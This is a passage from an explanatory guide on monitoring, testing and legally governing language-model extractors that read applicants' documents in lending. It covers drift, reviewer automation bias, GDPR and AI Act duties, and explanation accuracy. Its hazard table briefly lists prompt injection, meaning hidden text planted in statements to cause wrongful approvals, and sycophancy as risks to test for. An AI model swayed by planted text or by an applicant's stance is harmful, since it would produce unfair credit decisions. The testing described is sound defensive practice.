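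An alarm does not identify the cause. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* distinguishes suppliers' updates from local changes, such as new patient groups or report formats, because they may need different responses. The fixed set helps to tell them apart. If its labels have changed, something in the pipeline has changed. Otherwise, the lender should look for changes in its applicants and forms.

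Staff can also cause drift. Luijken and colleagues note that doctors who know which measurements a model uses may take them more carefully in patients they already suspect of having the disease. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that start dates matter might press applicants they consider risky for more detail, and the extraction errors would then vary with the officer's judgment of risk.

Unchanged distributions can also hide a serious problem. Suppose sensitivity falls to 0.80 and specificity to 0.65. The extractor now labels 4,800 people "stable" correctly and 1,400 wrongly. The total is still 6,200, so the PSI is zero, but 8.4% of the people labeled "stable" default instead of 6.9%.

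The lender can detect this quickly only if people keep labeling statements. If underwriters label 100 random statements a month, about 40 will come from people without stable incomes. At a specificity of 0.80, the extractor should mislabel about 8 of them. At 0.60 it would mislabel about 16, which would rarely happen by chance if specificity were still 0.80. A fall to 0.75 would add only two errors a month, so the lender would need to combine many months of labels to detect it. The sample must include refused applicants and statements the extractor labeled with high confidence, because the cases that staff already review are not typical.

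### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Repayment records are a poor early warning. If the lender measures default over 12 months, it will not have the full results of a faulty January update until the following January, and by then it will have made another year of loans. Missed first payments give an earlier but less reliable signal.

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so repayment records reveal bad approvals but not wrongful refusals. Suppose an update lowers sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 and leaves specificity at 0.80. The lender now refuses 1,800 people with stable incomes instead of 600. It approves 5,000 people in total instead of 6,200, and defaults fall from 430 to 370, though the default rate rises slightly, from 6.9% to 7.4%. A manager who looks at total defaults might think the system had improved.

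Retraining can make this blind spot permanent, because this lender refuses everyone labelled "not stable" and so collects no repayment records for that label after release. The lender can still measure the extractor's sensitivity by having people label refused applicants' statements, since those labels do not depend on repayment.

To learn how refused applicants would repay, the lender could approve a small random sample of them. Of 200 such people, about 35 would default, compared with about 14 of 200 ordinary approvals. The estimated default rate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The extra defaults would be expensive for such a rough estimate, and the lender should consider whether it is fair to lend to people when it expects many of them to struggle to repay. It could instead obtain other lenders' loan records, but those lenders also chose whom to accept.

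In a hospital, the decision can change the outcome. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient recovers, a correct alert may look like a false alarm in the record.

### Test the reviewers too

The earlier cost calculation assumed that reviewers correct every error they see. In practice, people may accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias. Measuring how accurately people work alone does not show how often this happens. The physicians in Schipper and colleagues' study labelled the original reports independently, so their 95% to 96% accuracy shows how well they read reports, but not whether they would have corrected the language model's errors.

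In Kapetanovic and colleagues' anchoring experiment, GPT-4.1 acted as the reviewer and corrected only about half as many wrong labels when it could see them as when it could not. People may behave differently, so the lender should test its own reviewers with planted errors.

The lender can take 200 statements with reference labels, attach a wrong label to half of them, and mix them into a practice queue. Some reviewers see the attached label and others do not. The lender compares the share of errors each group corrects and counts the correct labels that reviewers wrongly change.

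Suppose reviewers who see the label correct only 60% of the errors. In the earlier example, staff read 200 statements that contain 100 errors, and 40 more errors pass through automatically. The reviewers now miss 40, so 80 errors remain instead of 40. With a cost of 5 per review and 50 per error, the total rises from 3,000 to 5,000. If *c* is the share of errors that reviewers correct, a review is worth paying for only when

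50 × *c* × chance of error > 5

At *c* = 0.60, the chance of error must be above 16.7% to justify a review, compared with 10% for a perfect reviewer. Lowering the confidence cutoff to match would save money but leave more errors in place. Improving the reviews is better, for example by having staff record their own label before they see the extractor's.

### Set the limits in advance

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends warning thresholds, stop thresholds and a plan for returning to the previous version. It treats retraining as an option once staff know the cause of a problem, not as an automatic response. The limits below are examples for this lender. Crossing any of them before release blocks the launch. If the system crosses one after release, staff take over the affected decisions until someone finds the cause.

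| Hazard | Test | Measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction errors | Random human labels | Sensitivity and specificity | Either is 10 points below its release value |
| Sycophancy | Stance test on the whole pipeline | Changed decisions, less those that change between identical runs | More than 1% of decisions change |
| Protected attributes | Paired names and dialects, and labels by group | Direction of changed decisions, and gap in sensitivity | Changes favour one group beyond chance, or the gap exceeds 5 points |
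| Prompt injection | Text planted in copies of statements | Wrongful approvals | Any hidden text changes a decision |
| Miscalibration | Human labels on automated cases | Error rate | It exceeds the 5% target |
| New model version | Fixed document set | Decisions that were right and are now wrong | They exceed 2% of the set |
| Reviewers who defer | Planted errors | Share corrected | It is below 80% |

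## What the law requires when a score shapes a decision

The lender chose those limits itself, but the law adds others. Many legal duties fall on whoever makes the decision, so the supplier of an extractor can argue that its software only reads documents and that the lender decides. Whether this defence works depends on whether a company that only supplies a score has legal duties of its own.

### When a score is already a decision

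Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether a credit score can be such a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

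The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

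The SCHUFA case concerned a probability of repayment, but the reasoning seems to extend to a label that an outside supplier takes from a letter, if that label settles the outcome. In the lender's simplest pipeline, the lender refuses everyone labelled "not stable", so the label matters at least as much as SCHUFA's score did. The argument is weaker if the downstream model uses many features and the label affects only people near the cutoff. The lender can estimate the label's influence by switching it in past files and counting the decisions that change, though the Court didn't say what percentage would be enough.

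If the lender runs the extractor itself, its automatic refusal is the decision. Having an underwriter approve each result may not change this if the underwriter almost always follows the label, because the Court treated SCHUFA's score as a decision even though a bank acted on it afterwards.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has given explicit consent. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

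An automated decision can use sensitive data, including health, religion and ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A value such as "medical leave" is health data, and a reference to a Polish choir may reveal ethnic origin. This is another reason to extract only a start date and leave the rest of the statement out of the decision.

### What the applicant can ask to know

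The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessor told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and she must be able to understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that showing how much different data would have changed the result could be enough.

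The lender can do this easily for its downstream model. If the extractor labels the delivery driver "not stable", her estimated risk is 17.6%. It would be 6.9%, below the 9% cutoff, if the label were "stable". The lender can tell her that it refused the loan because its system did not find stable income in her statement, and that it would have approved it otherwise.

Trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal to explain. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. A lender that buys an extractor should therefore make sure its contract gives it access to the prompt, the output and the model version.

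### The AI Act looks at the whole pipeline

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, deciding eligibility for essential public benefits, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. A provider, the company responsible for developing a system, can claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one. Two other grounds for exemption cover systems that improve or check work a person has already completed.

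The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. The Act's examples of narrow procedural tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data, which could describe an extractor. Under the guidelines, however, software does not qualify as narrow and procedural if it scores input data or judges its value for the decision. A preparatory task must have very little effect on the assessment that follows.

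The Commission would also treat connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Without this provision, a company could avoid the rules by splitting its system into parts.

The exemption is never available for profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as economic situation or reliability. Applied to the lender, the draft would probably give these results:

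| Component | Exempt on its own? | Exempt inside the lender's pipeline? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts letters into fixed folders, such as "payslips" | Probably | Probably, if the sorting does not affect the assessment |
| Copies a job's start date into a field | Arguably, because it only structures data | Probably not, because the date feeds the decision |
| Labels income "stable" or "not stable" | Probably not, because it evaluates the person's economic situation | No |

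Extracting narrow facts makes errors easier to find, but it is unlikely to change the pipeline's high-risk classification. Human involvement does not change it either, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

Under the draft, a loan to a company falls outside the credit category even if the system also assesses the owner. For sole traders, the European Commission's example of an excluded system uses only business data, so adding a loan officer's remarks about the trader's character could bring a system into the category. According to DLA Piper (2026), systems that calculate a bank's risk-weighted exposure, which helps determine how much capital it must hold, are also typically out of scope. They lose that exclusion if the bank also uses them to score people.

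Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, note that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

The Act's requirements for the high-risk uses on this list apply from 2 December 2027, later than originally planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the date when it amended the Act in July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* summarises the new timetable. The GDPR duties already apply.

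Before the amendment, providers of high-risk systems could process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary. A European lender therefore has a clearer legal basis for comparing the extractor's errors between ethnic groups. Comparing errors by sex or age does not depend on this permission, because neither is on the GDPR's list of sensitive data.

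EIOPA issued an opinion in August 2025 on the governance of AI in insurance uses that are not high-risk. In it, EIOPA explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and expects controls in proportion to the risk, including records of data and modelling methods that make results traceable. For an insurer that extracts features from claim letters, useful records would include each feature's definition, the prompt and any later transformation of the value.

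### The United States has several separate rules

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 22, so a supplier's duties depend on the sector and on what the supplier does. In lending, the main duty to give reasons falls on the lender. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give specific principal reasons for a refusal. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is expressly insufficient, and "low text score" would be too.

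The regulation's sample form lists "temporary or irregular employment", which could be a valid reason if that is what the model counted against the applicant. The lender does not have to describe how or why the factor hurt her application. The American duty is therefore narrower than the European one, since a lender could comply without explaining how it read her statement.

A supplier may have its own duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to supply reports to lenders or employers can be a consumer reporting agency, which must follow rules on accuracy and disputes. A company that only licenses software for the lender to run has a stronger argument that it is not a consumer reporting agency.

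The law is less settled on *disparate impact*, the principle that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. A lender would need to check whether a final rule now applies, and state law may impose its own test. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so an agency cannot repeal it, and applicants can sue even if the agency declines to act.

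The closest American parallel to SCHUFA is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated screening and rejection to its software. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Together the rulings show that supplying a recommendation instead of the final decision is not a complete defence, though neither decided whether the software discriminated.

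New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers and employment agencies to obtain an independent bias audit within the year before using a covered hiring tool, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law covers scores and classifications as well as final decisions, but only if they substantially assist or replace human discretion. An output meets this test under the city's rules if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An extracted feature with the same weight as several others could therefore fall outside the law, even if it determines the outcome of many close cases.

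Supervisors also expect banks to manage model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that defined models broadly enough to include methods with qualitative inputs and quantitative outputs. An extractor that turns letters into probabilities fits that definition well. The agencies also expected banks to validate models bought from suppliers. Supervisors can revise guidance without new legislation, so a bank should check how the current version treats language models.

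### Explaining the reading is harder than explaining the decision

The lender can show exactly how the label "not stable" raised the driver's estimated risk, but not how the language model produced that label from her words. The model's calculation has no short, readable form, and the explanations it generates are unreliable evidence of what influenced its output.

Extracting a start date instead of a judgment removes much of this difficulty, because the lender can give the date itself as the reason.

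For a broader label, the lender can delete one sentence at a time and rerun the extractor. If deleting the sentence about January changes the label from "not stable" to "stable" in nine of ten runs, that sentence probably influenced the result. The test can miss a cause when two sentences each support the label, because deleting either one leaves the other. It can also mislead if deleting a sentence changes the meaning of those around it.

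### Tests of language-model explanations

Some lenders may want a language model to write the reasons for a refusal. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested this on two credit models trained on LendingClub loans. For each of 500 loans, they ranked 24 features by how much each had contributed to the prediction. They then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank the features, with and without access to the correct ranking.

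When the prompt contained the correct ranking, the models copied it with only one error in 3,000 answers, which changed "delinquencies in past 2 years" to "2 months". They did much worse when they had to work out the four most important features from the loan's details and the predicted risk.

| Credit model | Correct features among the four named, no examples | With two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
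| Logistic regression | 6% to 20% | 18% to 52% |
| XGBoost (a more complex model) | 10% to 23% | 20% to 38% |

Choosing four of the 24 features at random would get about 17% right, so several of these results are no better than chance. The language models probably listed factors that usually matter in lending instead of those that mattered in this credit model. Newer language models may be more accurate, but their answers would still be estimates of something the lender can calculate directly.

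A language model given the correct factors behind a prediction can still explain it incorrectly. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model the main factors behind a credit prediction and asked it for a two- or three-sentence explanation. In the case they audited, an applicant with an income of $92,000 had requested a loan of the same amount, and the estimated default risk was 94%. The explanation attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, all of which had slightly lowered the estimate. It omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor.

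This was a single case with a model of only 2.7 billion parameters, so it gives no error rate. It does show that a fluent explanation can lead an applicant to work on the wrong problem. Pratama and Tseng propose checking automatically that every factor in the text was in the prompt, that its stated direction matches the calculation, and that the largest factor appears. If a check fails, the system uses a fixed template. For a lender with only a few features, using the template every time would be simpler and safer.

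The calculated factors can also be uncertain. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME, two common methods for estimating how much each feature contributes to a complex model's predictions. The methods agreed on eight of the ten most important features overall but only one of the top three. A lender that reports the top few reasons could give different ones depending on which method it uses. With a logistic regression, the lender can calculate the contributions directly from the weights, but it still has to choose a comparison point, such as the average applicant.

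A reason can also be accurate about the model but misleading about the decision. In the same study, an internal loan grade already reflected past defaults, so the credit model gave little separate weight to the default record. An explanation that listed only the grade would hide the default that lowered it. Similarly, the label "Income not stable" can hide a wrong start date, so the notice should include the fact the label is based on.

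### Keep records that let an applicant contest a reading

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU distinguished the right to an explanation from the right to check that personal data are correct. The applicant needs both, since an accurate explanation of a decision based on a misread date does not correct the date. The Court also treated the credit profile that the company had generated as data the customer could ask to see. An extracted label would probably count too, because it is a statement about an identifiable person. The lender should therefore save these records when it makes the decision:

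| Record | What the applicant or a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Image of the page and the text taken from it | Whether the software converted the document correctly |
| Source passage for the feature | Whether the words support the value |
| Feature definition and full prompt | Whether the lender followed its own rule |
| Model version and settings | Which system produced the reading |
| Raw output of every run and the final value | Whether the model or later code made the mistake |
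| Risk estimate, cutoff and result with the other value | Whether the reading changed the decision |
| Any correction, with its date, reason and author | Whether the lender acted on the objection |

The lender cannot replace these records by running the extractor again later, because the model may no longer be available or may give a different answer. But the GDPR lets the lender keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires. The lender should set a retention period long enough to cover complaints and legal claims, and restrict access to the original documents.

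Suppose the record for the delivery driver shows that the extractor based the label "not stable" on her sentence about January. She can point to the definition's rule on seasonal dips and to her four years with the same firm. A reviewer then corrects the label and reruns the downstream model, which reverses the refusal. If the reviewer corrected the label without repeating the decision, the refusal would stand.

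Another applicant might have ten months of regular pay and a permanent contract. The extractor's "not stable" label is correct under the 12-month rule, so her objection is to the rule. Unless the reviewer has authority to consider the contract and depart from the rule, her right to contest the decision has little practical value.

One successful objection can also reveal errors in other files. If the extractor misread the driver's seasonal work, the lender can use the saved prompt and model version to find other seasonal workers the same system refused, and review their cases without waiting for them to complain.
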